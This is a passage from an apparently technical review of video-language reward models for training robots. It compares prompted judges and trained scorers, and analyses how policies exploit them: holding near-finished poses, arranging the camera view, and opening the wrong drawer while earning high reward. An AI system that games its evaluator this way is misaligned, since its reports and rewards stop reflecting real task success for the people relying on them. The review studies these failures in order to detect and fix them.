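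Song and colleagues collected 840 hard questions from existing benchmarks, 210 of them about time. On those 210, GPT-6 Astra answered 83.7% correctly, Claude Fable 5.1 77.7% and human volunteers 68.0%. Both models could use tools to extract more frames and zoom in. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.2% with such tools and 56.2% without them. No open model exceeded 21%, but the team had removed questions that a small open model could answer, which put small models at a disadvantage.

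These questions also cover counting, speed and finding when an event happens, so the 83.7% score doesn't measure order alone. Results on Video-MME-v2 have the same problem. *Rethinking Video Agents* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 79.1% on that benchmark's temporal reasoning questions, or 80.8% with tools. But in Song and colleagues' test, shuffling the frames didn't reduce accuracy on the benchmark as a whole, so many of its questions probably don't depend on order.

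### Comparing two orders and judging one clip

Many tests let a model compare two possibilities, while a reward model has to judge each episode separately. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations*. A video model was right 64% of the time when asked which of two events came first. When it scored a correct and a reordered claim about the same video separately, it gave the correct claim the higher score only 52% of the time, close to chance. In both formats, it distinguished events that happened from events that didn't more than 90% of the time.

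Their score is the model's preference for answering "Yes" over "No" when asked whether a claim fits the video. They split it into two parts. If $s^+$ is the score of the correct claim and $s^-$ that of the reordered one, then

$$b = \frac{s^+ + s^-}{2}, \qquad \delta = s^+ - s^-.$$

Here $b$ is the general level of the scores for that video, and $\delta$ is the part of the scores that depends on the order of actions. Across videos, $b$ varied about twice as much as $\delta$.

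A reward compares different videos with one sentence, so variation in $b$ matters a great deal. Suppose video 1 shows the actions in the requested order and video 2 shows them in the opposite order. Against the requested sentence, video 1 scores $b_1 + \delta_1/2$ and video 2 scores $b_2 - \delta_2/2$. The wrong video wins whenever

$$b_2 - b_1 > \frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2}{2}.$$

An agent could therefore make up for doing things in the wrong order by raising $b$, perhaps by giving the camera a clearer view of the objects.

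Results on Vinoground are consistent with this. *The Shape of Time* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B with eight frames per video. The model chose the right caption for both videos in 50.0% of pairs, but the right video for both captions in only 31.8%, where guessing would get 25%. The model did worse at choosing between videos, which is what a reward model has to do.

Choi and colleagues address this by training the model to score a correct claim above reordered versions of it for the same video, and report that this improved judgments of order in several models. However, an agent can change only the video, which this training keeps fixed. How easily an agent could raise $b$ also depends on how much $b$ varies between episodes filmed in one room by one camera. It probably varies less there than across a collection of unrelated videos, but an agent that controls its own camera, as in Minecraft, can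 change $b$ more.

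## General video-language models prompted to judge success

MineCLIP, S3D and ViCLIP turn a clip and a sentence into vectors separately, then compare the two. A generative video-language model takes the frames and the sentence together as one input and answers in words, so a designer can simply ask it whether the robot has finished. If the designer wants a graded score, the model's confidence in each possible answer can supply one. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, takes the model's raw scores $z_1$ for "true" and $z_0$ for "false" and, apart from some calibration constants, computes

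$$p = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0}+e^{z_1}}.$$

A generative model can look for whatever the prompt mentions, whereas a separate video encoder has to summarise the clip without any information about the task. The prompt can also be much longer and list conditions such as "the gripper has let go of the can". But generative models can be slow. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to estimate a robot's progress, which took about nine seconds per frame. Designers therefore often show these models only a few frames, or ask for one judgment per episode.

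### High reward and no success in nut assembly

Gumbsch and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B the instruction and five frames spread evenly over the episode so far, and prompted it to output 1 for success or 0 for failure. In one experiment, they used its output after every step as the reward for training a simulated arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. Across five training runs, the reward rose but the arm never completed the task, even though the agent could also draw on a policy that imitated experts, as in the team's RoboCLIP test.

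The paper doesn't describe what the arm did to earn the reward. One clue is that the judge, when shown a successful demonstration, reported success well before the nut was on the peg, in some cases while the arm was still picking it up. A static exploit would be to lift the nut and hold it in the air. Using five frames would do little to prevent this, because most of them show the held pose if the arm reaches it early, as with RoboCLIP's 32 frames.

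The team blames frequent false positives, but the false-positive rate on the demonstrations for this task was only 5.3%. The more serious problem may be that the judge recognised just 0.6% of the clips in which the nut was on the peg. At that rate, an agent that finished the task and left the nut there for 80 steps would earn a total reward of about 0.5, while one that spent those steps holding a pose the judge misclassified as success would earn 80.

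### Rewriting the instruction from a few demonstrations

The team's remedy, Demo2Reward, changes the wording of the instruction and leaves the model's weights frozen. It needs 3 to 10 successful demonstrations and works as follows:

1. Label every step of each demonstration according to whether the task is complete.
2. Cut each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at successive steps, so that 100 steps give 100 clips.
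3. Have the judge rate all the clips using the current instruction.
4. Give a second model the instruction, a labelled demonstration, the error rates and five misjudged clips, and ask it for a better instruction.
5. Have the judge rate the clips again, and keep the new instruction only if it raises the objective below.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for 100 rounds. Do ten such runs and use the best instruction from any of them.

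The objective is

$$\hat O = \text{TNR} + 0.01\,\text{TPR},$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rates 0, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it rates 1. Removing one percentage point of false positives is therefore worth as much as going from recognising no successes to recognising all of them. An instruction that makes the judge always answer 0 scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and the search rarely recovers once it finds one. This is why the team does ten runs.

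The table shows the rates on the demonstration clips, in per cent, for the four tasks with published figures.

| Task | False positives before | False positives after | Successes recognised before | Successes recognised after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1 | 0 | 100 | 68.8 |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4 | 0 | 33.3 | 6.7 |
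| Pull a box with a stick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41.3 |

The zeros are less reassuring than they look because the team chose the instructions using these same clips. The clips also all come from successful demonstrations, so none shows a robot dropping the nut or holding its arm beside the peg until the episode ends. The stick task had no false positives to begin with, so any improvement there must have come from recognising success more often.

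Some of the new wording blocks an obvious exploit. For the can task, the judge should answer 1 only if the can sits stably in a compartment and the gripper has let go and stopped moving, which rules out holding the can over the container. The instruction for the stick task, however, describes a blue stick as red, and the team suggests that such descriptions match how the model perceives the scene. Under one alternative instruction for closing a box with its lid, the judge checks only whether the robot has lifted the box off the table and a green dot is visible on top. This instruction doesn't mention the lid, so an agent could satisfy it without closing anything, yet policies trained with it reached success rates similar to those of the other versions. The imitation policy may have kept the trained policies close to a real solution.

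All the published rewrites also include an instruction to judge success from the final frame, partly because the second model's prompt defines success that way. This makes a clip judge behave more like a frame judge, although checking a condition such as "not in motion" still requires more than one frame.

### Results against baselines that all received video

In the main experiments, including the RoboCLIP test described earlier, the team asked for one judgment at the end of each episode. They plot success rates on the four Meta-World tasks without listing the values, so the table gives their descriptions of the results.

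| Source of reward | Frames per judgment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | Peaks at about 60–80% |
| Demo2Reward | 5 | Up to 40% higher with the new instructions; close to the true reward at pushing a mug |
| Same judge, original instruction | 5 | Above zero on some tasks |
| GVL | 5, plus the first frame and 10 from a demonstration | Above zero on some tasks |
| RoboReward | Whole video | No meaningful success |
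| RoboCLIP | 32 | No meaningful success |

None of these baselines scored a single image, so the results compare judges and instructions but provide little evidence about the value of extra frames. GVL, which prompts a larger Qwen3-VL model for a completion percentage, comes closest to a frame scorer. It shuffles the frames so that the model can't rely on their order, and the team used only its estimate for the last frame.

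Demo2Reward also worked on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. Over three training runs, its policies did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, and after about 100 episodes their success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction. The true reward used only the gripper's position, so it was a stand-in for whether the lid covered the pot.

A simpler way to cut false positives is to require more confidence before counting an episode as a success. *VLAW* (2026) gave a lightly fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B sixteen frames and found that it answered "yes" too often. Requiring the probability of "yes" to exceed 0.8 significantly reduced false positives. But a policy could still find footage that the model wrongly scores above the threshold.

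### GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as the only reward

Larger models have the same weakness. Schroeder and colleagues trained robots on 40 tasks, starting from random behaviour, without demonstrations or a true reward. GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro estimated percentage progress from the previous and current frames of an external camera and the model's own previous estimate. Agents reached at least 50% success on seven tasks with GPT-5 and five with Gemini 3 Pro. The failures were mainly reward hacking, in which the final policy earned high progress estimates while its true success stayed near zero.

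The team reviewed 100 episodes by hand and sorted the failures by their main error. The most common error for both models was reporting success that the footage contradicted (42% of failures with GPT-5 and 38% with Gemini 3 Pro). They judged hidden objects to be lifted, and objects near the gripper to be grasped. Policies learned to arrange objects or the camera view to produce these errors. These are scene exploits, similar to the false grasp that deceived OpenAI's human evaluators in 2017.

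The prompts may have made matters worse because a judge that overestimates progress at 80% receives that figure as context for its next estimate. Gemini's prompt included a warning that the previous figure might be wrong and a request for conservative estimates, while GPT-5's included neither. The team didn't test how much this mattered.

Other results are more favourable to prompted judges. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrained a robot policy on episodes that a success classifier had accepted. In one round, the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures. Prompted vision-language models, given nine frames from each of two cameras, rejected failures that the classifier had accepted. But the policy had not been trained on these models' judgments, so the result shows that a second judge can catch exploits of the first. It does not show that the second judge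 would resist exploits if a policy were trained on its judgments.

In *Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulated homes using feedback from a prompted judge. The judge, a frozen model, first describes how the scene changes from frame to frame, then scores its own description from 0 to 3 without looking at the frames again. They report that it had a false-positive rate near zero and gave better feedback for learning than the single-image and embedding methods they tested. The judge also received a list of the agent's actions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra frames alone. The agent could exploit that list, since it chooses its actions and might learn a sequence that looks like success.

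### Faults that GPT-4V caught, missed and invented

A robot can finish a task badly, for example by forcing a cabinet door and damaging its hinge, and a judge that checks only for success would reward it. In *Task Success is not Enough*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4V, OpenAI's main vision model at the time, could criticise such behaviour. They collected 175 videos of household tasks, mostly filmed with a hand-held grabber that looks like a robot gripper, and built 114 test cases from them. They gave GPT-4V up to 30 frames per video and asked it to list anything undesirable.

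The video-language model caught 69% of the faults that people had marked, such as sauce dripping onto a counter. Only 62% of its criticisms were valid. Of 262 criticisms, 116 contained errors about what the video showed, often describing events that never happened. When the model identified a real fault, only 69% of its explanations of the cause were good enough for a robot to act on. In one trial, a robot was told that it had dripped sauce while moving a spoon, and it took a different path when it should have waited for the spoon to drain.

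GPT-4V did worse on good videos. It criticised 94% of them, compared with 93% of the bad ones, so the absence of criticism would have been useless as a reward. It did much better at comparisons, preferring the good video to the bad one 96% of the time. But given two good videos or two bad ones, it reported a nonexistent flaw in one of them, which would add noise to a reward based on comparisons.

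Guan and colleagues traced most of GPT-4V's errors to perception. When they replaced the video with a written account of what happened, GPT-4 correctly identified the fault in 110 of 114 cases. When people told GPT-4V which of the events it had described were not in the video, 98% of its remaining criticisms were valid, though the share of faults it caught fell to 63%. The people making these corrections had perfect information, and an automatic checker would make errors.

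GPT-4V reported faults that weren't there, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reported successes that hadn't happened. The models and tasks differ, but the prompts may partly explain the results, since GPT-4V was asked about faults and the other two were asked about progress.

### The same judge with more or fewer frames

The cleanest test of whether clips are harder to exploit would be to train policies on one judge and change only the number of frames. Gumbsch and colleagues came close to this by training policies on two tasks, closing a box and pushing a mug, with Qwen3-VL-8B judging the whole video, five frames or only the final frame. Five frames produced the best policies, which is direct evidence that a few frames can be better than one but that more are not always better. The team suspects that long inputs make the judgment harder for the model.

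But the comparison used the original instructions, and five frames might help less once the instructions tell the judge to look at the last frame.

Schroeder and colleagues varied the context they gave GPT-5 and Gemini on ten simple Meta-World tasks. Providing the previous and current frames worked best, and adding the first frame of the episode didn't help and sometimes hurt. They don't describe a version that used only the current frame.

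Tests on recordings show a clearer benefit from extra frames. Chen took a judge fine-tuned on robot videos and tested it on 459 episodes from unfamiliar labs and robots. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.776 with only the final frame and 0.890 with ten frames. The extra frames therefore halved the share of pairs in the wrong order. The model it was built on scored 0.880 with four frames and 0.900 with ten, although the wording of the prompt also changed. With four frames, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.862 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.861, so both put about one pair in seven in the wrong order. Chen did not use any of these judges to train a policy.

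Most of the benefit of video may come from including the first frame as well as the last. *RoboRouter* (2026), a system that chooses which of several existing policies should handle a task, uses a model to evaluate past attempts. When the model received only the first and last frames of each attempt, the system succeeded 79.25% of the time in simulation and 48% on real robots. When the model also received six frames in between, the figures were 79.95% and 46%. The policies didn't train on the evaluations, so they had no chance to learn exploits that the middle frames might have revealed.

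None of these experiments reports both the judge's reward and the true reward for each number of frames, so we can't tell whether the extra frames removed exploits or just made the reward easier to learn from.

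## Reward models trained on robot videos that include failures

Instead of prompting a general model, a designer can train a reward model on robot videos. The obvious source is Open X-Embodiment, which has about a million recordings of real robots from many laboratories, but it consists mostly of successful demonstrations. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) argues that recordings of failures are scarce because they are costly to collect and because researchers often filter them out or withhold them.

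This shortage matters because an agent in training fails most of the time. Suppose a scorer learns to estimate progress only from successful videos, where the right answer for each frame is the fraction of the video that has passed. The scorer can fit this data well by raising its estimate with every frame, whatever the robot is doing, because the right answer rises throughout every training video. An agent that dropped a cup and kept moving would then earn a rising score. Four models published between 2024 and 2026 were therefore also trained on failures, some recorded and some made by editing successful videos.

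### Random actions in Video-Language Critic

Alakuijala and colleagues built Video-Language Critic from CLIP's weights. The model takes twelve frames from across an episode. A transformer combines the frames' vectors with the caption's and outputs a score after each frame. For training, they recorded 2,000 successes in 50 Meta-World tasks and made 1,600 failures by replacing the demonstrator's actions with random ones 70% of the time.

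With $S(v_{1:t}, c)$ for the score of the first $t$ frames against caption $c$, the training loss over $N$ pairs is

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{match}} + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\max\big(S(v^i_{1:t},c^i)-S(v^i_{1:t+1},c^i),\,0\big).$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{match}}$ is the usual contrastive loss, with the failures added as negative examples. The other term applies only to successful videos and penalises any drop in the score as the video continues.

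The team tested the design on 19 scenes from another simulator. For each scene, the videos showed the robot grasping at different objects, and only one video matched the instruction. A version that encoded video and caption separately, then compared them by cosine similarity, gave the right video the top score 60.0% of the time. Processing the two together raised this to 80.0%, and adding the ranking term raised it to 88.4%. The ranking term's benefit is less certain, because the spread between runs was about five points.

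These failures teach the model to reject aimless movement in a scene that contains the right objects. They are less likely to include a convincing motion exploit, such as a smooth sweep past the handle, because random actions seldom produce one. Videos of other tasks give some protection against scene exploits. The training data and loss cover static exploits least, because no training video shows a robot holding a nearly finished pose and the ranking term is zero when a score stays level.

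### Rewound videos in ReWiND

Zhang and colleagues created examples of failure for ReWiND by playing part of a successful video backwards. If the video reverses just after a robot grasps a cup, the robot appears to let go and back away. ReWiND learns to estimate progress from 0 to 1 at every frame, and its estimate should fall during the reversed part.

Take a ten-frame video of a robot picking up a cup. Cut it after frame 6 and add the previous four frames in reverse order:

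| Position in the new video | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Target progress | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A model that simply raises its estimate by 0.1 per frame would give 1.0 at position 10, where the target is 0.2. The squared error there is $0.8^2 = 0.64$, so training pushes the model away from counting frames. With $R$ for the estimate and $z$ for the instruction, the loss for a video of $T$ frames, cut at frame $i$ and rewound by $k$ frames, is

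$$\sum_{t=1}^{i}\Big(R(o_{1:t},z)-\tfrac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{k}\Big(R([o_{1:i},o_{i-1:i-t}],z)-\tfrac{i-t}{T}\Big)^2.$$

ReWiND also trains on ordinary forward videos, and on videos paired with the wrong instruction, for which the target is zero throughout.

Each original frame has the same target whether the video plays forward or backward. For example, frame 4 has a target of 0.4 at both position 4 and position 8. A scorer that rated only the latest frame could therefore fit every target in the table, so rewinding does not force the model to learn the direction of movement. Rewinding may mainly stop the model from treating longer videos as better.

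ReWiND's ablations fit this reading. ReWiND marks the position of only the first frame, because a model that knows every frame's position can "cheat". Marking every position raised the correlation between reward and time on unfamiliar successful videos from 0.79 to 0.85. But it lowered the rank correlation for ordering failed, nearly successful and successful attempts from 0.82 to 0.71. Removing the rewound videos lowered that rank correlation further, to 0.56.

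Those attempts came from policies at different stages of training on 17 unfamiliar Meta-World tasks, so they resemble the footage a reward model has to score. LIV, which scores single frames, reached 0.47 after further training on the same demonstrations. Video-Language Critic, which scores clips, was worse at recognising failure, with a score of −0.18, even though its scores rose more steadily than LIV's on successful videos. Its training data here contained only successful demonstrations, without the random-action failures that its designers used.

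Rewound videos cover the loss of progress, as when a robot opens a drawer and closes it again, but not a gripper that makes the right motion in the air beside the handle, because every frame comes from a successful attempt. Videos paired with the wrong instruction help against scene exploits when the task shown looks clearly different from the task described. A static exploit can survive even perfect progress estimates, because ReWiND gives its estimate as the reward at every step.

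### New instructions and shortened videos in RoboReward

*RoboReward* describes two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained from Qwen3-VL on 45,072 examples. They watch a whole episode and give one score at the end, from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion. Some training videos come from RoboArena, a project in which people scored real robots' attempts, including failures. The rest come from successful Open X-Embodiment recordings, which the team turned into failures in two ways:

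- They kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes partial success at putting it on a shelf, and no success at cleaning the pot.
- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that it ends with the task unfinished.

Another model checked each new example, and people checked all 2,831 examples in the test set. The 8B model's scores were off by 0.665 points on average, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini and 0.892 for Qwen3-VL 8B before this training. The 4B model's average error was 0.845, and the table shows how it changed without the edited examples.

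| Training data for the 4B model | Error on the whole test | Error on RoboArena videos |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The edited examples greatly reduced the error on the whole test, but barely changed it on RoboArena, whose failures came from real policies. *RoboReward* treats the overall gain as evidence of broader generalisation, since RoboArena covers only one robot platform. That may be right, but the rest of the test contains failures made by the same editing methods, so part of the gain could come from learning to recognise the edits.

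Changing the instruction is a direct defence against scene exploits if the false instruction names something the robot might plausibly confuse with the target. Cutting videos short covers robots that stop before finishing, including some static exploits, but a shortened video doesn't show the long pause that follows. Neither edit produces a new movement, so many motion exploits remain uncovered. The scoring rules also treat failing to let go of an object as a minor fault when the object is in the right place, so a robot that never opens its gripper can still earn 4 out of 5.

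### Comparisons between attempts in Robometer

Robometer, the reward model Luo and colleagues used to train the policy that opened the wrong drawer, uses more failure data than the other three. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people, for *ROBOMETER*. Many show failures and have no progress labels. It is hard to say whether a robot that lifts a cup and drops it has made 30% progress or none, but much easier to say that a successful attempt was better.

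Robometer therefore learns from three losses at once:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{preference}} + \mathcal L_{\text{progress}} + \mathcal L_{\text{success}}.$$

The preference loss trains the model to take an instruction and two eight-frame videos and predict which video shows the better attempt. The worse video may be a real failure, a less complete attempt, a video of another task, or a successful video with a rewound section. The other losses train the model to estimate progress and the probability of success at each frame of one video.

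Liang and colleagues report an average gain of 14% in rank correlation over the best earlier models, and a 32% relative gain in distinguishing successful from suboptimal attempts. The 32% gain matches a rise in Kendall's tau from 0.50 for RoboReward 4B to 0.66, although their results table lists 0.64 rather than 0.66. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, 0.50 means 75% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.66 means 83%. The test recordings came from three institutions and were in none of the models' training data.

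The table separates the effects of the training methods. The middle column shows how steadily estimates rise during successful videos, and the last shows Kendall's tau.

| Version | Rise during successes | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Robometer, progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Robometer, with preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Robometer, with preferences and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
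| ReWiND's design, trained on Robometer's data | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The three Robometer versions barely differed in how steadily their estimates rose, but the ranking score doubled. A designer who checked only successful videos would miss nearly all of this improvement. Preferences helped even without failed attempts, presumably because rewound videos and other tasks already gave the model bad examples to compare. The poor result for ReWiND's small network suggests that this much data helps little without a large pretrained model.

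Robometer's training covers all three kinds of exploit to some extent. Its failed attempts can include stalled robots and near misses, and its mismatched instructions discourage rewarding the wrong task. But two random instructions seldom differ only in "middle drawer" and "upper drawer", which is probably why the wrong-drawer failure remained. Liang and colleagues warn that Robometer may miss rare or subtle failures, and that the camera cannot show contact forces or how secure a grip is. Eight frames from a long episode can also miss a brief mistake.

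### Training objectives under equal conditions

Video-Language Critic, ReWiND, RoboReward and Robometer differ in data, pretrained models and training losses, so their scores don't show which loss is best. In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) compared losses for an older group of frame scorers, keeping the data and pretrained model the same. They trained SigLIP2 on 132 expert Meta-World demonstrations with each of six losses, then tested the resulting models on three tasks left out of training.

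The best result came from a simple triplet loss. For an instruction $v$, an earlier frame $x_i$ and a later frame $x_j$, it is

$$\max\big(0,\ S(v,x_i)-S(v,x_j)+\alpha\big),$$

which is zero only when the later frame scores higher by at least the margin $\alpha$. It resembles the ranking term in Video-Language Critic, which has no margin and allows the score to stay level.

On pairs of moments from random and suboptimal attempts, training with the triplet loss gave a higher score to the moment with the higher true reward 68.9% of the time. The figure was 66.4% with the more complicated objective from R3M, a robot vision model, and 52.1% with LIV's. On expert videos, the triplet loss and R3M's objective were practically tied, with correlations between score and time of 0.63 and 0.61. The advantage over R3M is small enough that the ranking could change with another set of tasks, but there is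 a fairly strong case against assuming that a complicated loss is better.

No objective worked well for opening a door. When Roy and colleagues combined the camera views, the average correlation with the expert's progress was close to zero for the triplet loss and R3M. They attribute the poor results to the task's several steps. They trained no policies and used no failures in training, so their results don't show whether failure data matters more than the choice of loss. In Robometer's ablation, which is more informative on that question, adding failures raised the ranking score from 0.54 to 0.64 with the same pretrained model.

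### Examples of real bad behaviour

Tian and colleagues make the strongest case that edited successes cannot replace real failures. They tested ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL (run with GPT-5) on RoboArena recordings that people had scored. For each pair of attempts at the same task, they checked whether the model gave the higher score to the attempt the human evaluator preferred. Guessing would match the evaluator half the time. The models matched 72–77% of the time on picking up and placing objects, but only 52–62% on using tools.

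In one of the team's own videos, a robot had to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, yet all three models gave high rewards. In another, a robot spilled nuts outside the plate while pouring, and the scores from ReWiND and GVL kept rising. Rewinding videos of successful pours could not have taught ReWiND about this failure, because the rewound videos show nuts going back into the cup, not landing on the table.

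Two features of the test may make the models look worse than they are. Tian and colleagues trained ReWiND on Open X-Embodiment alone, while ReWiND's designers also use demonstrations from the target environment. In the designers' ablation, leaving those demonstrations out reduced the rank correlation on attempts from 0.82 to 0.18. Tian and colleagues also ranked attempts by adding up the reward at every step, which can favour a robot that reaches a promising position early and stays there, so some of the disagreement with people may come from this summing.

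GVL then received examples of failure in its prompt, without being retrained. Written descriptions helped very little. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as pushing and placing. On pouring and tool use, GVL also needed a reward for every step of the failed attempt, which improved accuracy by about 10%.

The team had no human labels for individual steps, so it sampled ten sets of rewards from GVL and kept one set that agreed with the human preference between two attempts. The failures in the prompt came from the same tasks as the test videos, so the benefit could be smaller for a task with no recorded failures.

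One objection is that cameras miss forces and other physical signals, which more videos of failures would not supply. Tian and colleagues answer that their human evaluators could judge the behaviour without those signals. This is a good answer for spilled nuts and collisions, but a weaker one for a loose grip that has not yet slipped, which people might also misjudge.

### Policies trained on the learned rewards

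A reward model's benchmark accuracy matters only if it leads to better behaviour. In simulation, *RoboReward* found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained with that model. The table shows the main real-robot results.

| Scorer | Task | Success before | Success after | Comparison |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| ReWiND | Five tasks with a two-armed robot | 12% | 68% | Video-Language Critic: 8% to 10% |
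| RoboReward 8B | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | 5% | 50% | Human reward: 75% |
| RoboReward 8B | Open a drawer | 10% | 80% | Human reward: 90% |
| Robometer | Put a bowl on a table | 20% | 85% | RoboReward 4B: 55% |
| Robometer | Put corn in a pot, then put on the lid | 20% | 70% | RoboReward 4B: 20% |

The robots clearly learned, but some experiments gave them less opportunity to exploit the reward than others. During ReWiND's training, a person identified successes, gave a bonus for each and ended the episode, which limits what an agent can gain by stalling. In Meta-World, policies trained on the bonus alone almost never succeeded on eight new tasks, while ReWiND's had a 79% success rate, about twice that of policies trained with Video-Language Critic. ReWiND's estimates therefore helped the policies learn, but the experiment doesn't test them as the only reward.

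Video-Language Critic's own results have the same limitation. On 25 tasks from its training set, the success rate was 58% with only the heavily weighted success signal used in the team's RoboCLIP comparison, and 78% when the critic's score was added. With a critic trained on Open X-Embodiment instead, the success rate was 63%.

RoboReward and Robometer judged success without a person. In the bowl task, Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The episode then ended early, and the policy learned from the mistake as if it were a success. This is a scene exploit observed during training, even though RoboReward's training data included deliberately mismatched instructions. The comparison used the smaller RoboReward model, so the 8B version might have done better.

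General models made similar errors. In one episode from *RoboReward*'s robot experiments, the gripper came down beside the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5. When asked to describe the video, it wrote that the gripper had grasped the handle and pulled. Training on its scores raised success on the drawer task to 45%, compared with 80% for RoboReward 8B.

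Most of the robots in the table started with policies that sometimes succeeded. Schroeder and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro a harder test, because their robots started from random behaviour. Their own model, SOLE-R1, learned from simulated demonstrations with random deviations and real videos with reversed sections. It succeeded on 24 of 40 unfamiliar tasks, while the baselines, including ReWiND, RoboReward and Robometer, succeeded on fewer than ten.

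SOLE-R1 may still be vulnerable to static exploits. In simulation, its progress labels combine the object's distance from the goal with the gripper's distance from the object, so moving the gripper closer to the object counts as progress even if the object doesn't move. The team also uses the progress estimate itself as the reward at each step, after finding potential-based shaping unnecessary.

### When success and wrong-object failures rise together

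RoboReward 8B showed the same weakness as Robometer when used for training on Luo and colleagues' drawer task. Success rose by 5.9 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6. Robometer's published training recipe, which subtracts a small penalty at each step and ends the episode when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6, did no better. In a related set of drawer episodes, 73% of real successes and 89% of wrong-drawer failures exceeded that threshold.

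Robometer would have passed an ordinary accuracy check. On attempts by the untrained policy, it gave a random success a higher score than a random failure 85.0% of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, however, the figure was only 53.9%, little better than chance. The overall figure is a weighted average:

$$A = \lambda A_{\text{wrong drawer}} + (1-\lambda)A_{\text{other failures}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. It was about 17% here, which implies that Robometer beat chance easily on the other failures, with a figure of about 91%. Those failures made little progress and were easy to recognise, so they hid the error that mattered.

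Luo and colleagues explain the rise in both outcomes with a standard result about training that penalises a policy for moving too far from its starting point. If $p_0(\tau)$ is the initial probability of an attempt $\tau$ and $r(\tau)$ its reward, the best policy has

$$p(\tau)\propto p_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common when its average reward is above the average for all attempts. It does not have to score higher than success.

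As an invented example, suppose that successes score 0.7, wrong-drawer failures 0.6 and all other failures 0.1. With the initial policy's success and failure rates, the average score is about 0.27. Opening the right drawer and opening the wrong one both score well above that average, so training makes both more frequent. Training can therefore make the policy open the wrong drawer more often even when the scorer ranks every success above every wrong-drawer failure.

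The result changes when two outcomes are direct alternatives. In a block-stacking task, the initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube meant not stacking the right one. Luo and colleagues used Robometer's scores on the initial policy's attempts to predict which of three arrangements would produce an exploit. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. A designer can run this check before training, but has to know which failures to look for.

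To fix this, the team re-rendered each simulated episode, returning every object not named in the instruction to its original position. Opening the upper drawer then earns nothing, because the re-rendered video shows that drawer unchanged. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, almost the same as training on the simulator's true signal. The team then ran the simulation-trained policies on a real robot, with 120 trials for each row below.

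| Training reward | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---:|---:|
| None beyond the initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Robometer on re-rendered episodes | 18.3% | 10.8% |
| Simulator's true signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The repair needs no labelled failures or new training for Robometer, but the designer must be able to re-render the scene and list the objects that should not move. A scene is easy to re-render in a simulator but not from footage of a real kitchen. The repair also would not catch a robot that handles the correct object badly, because the re-rendered video still contains everything that happens to that object.
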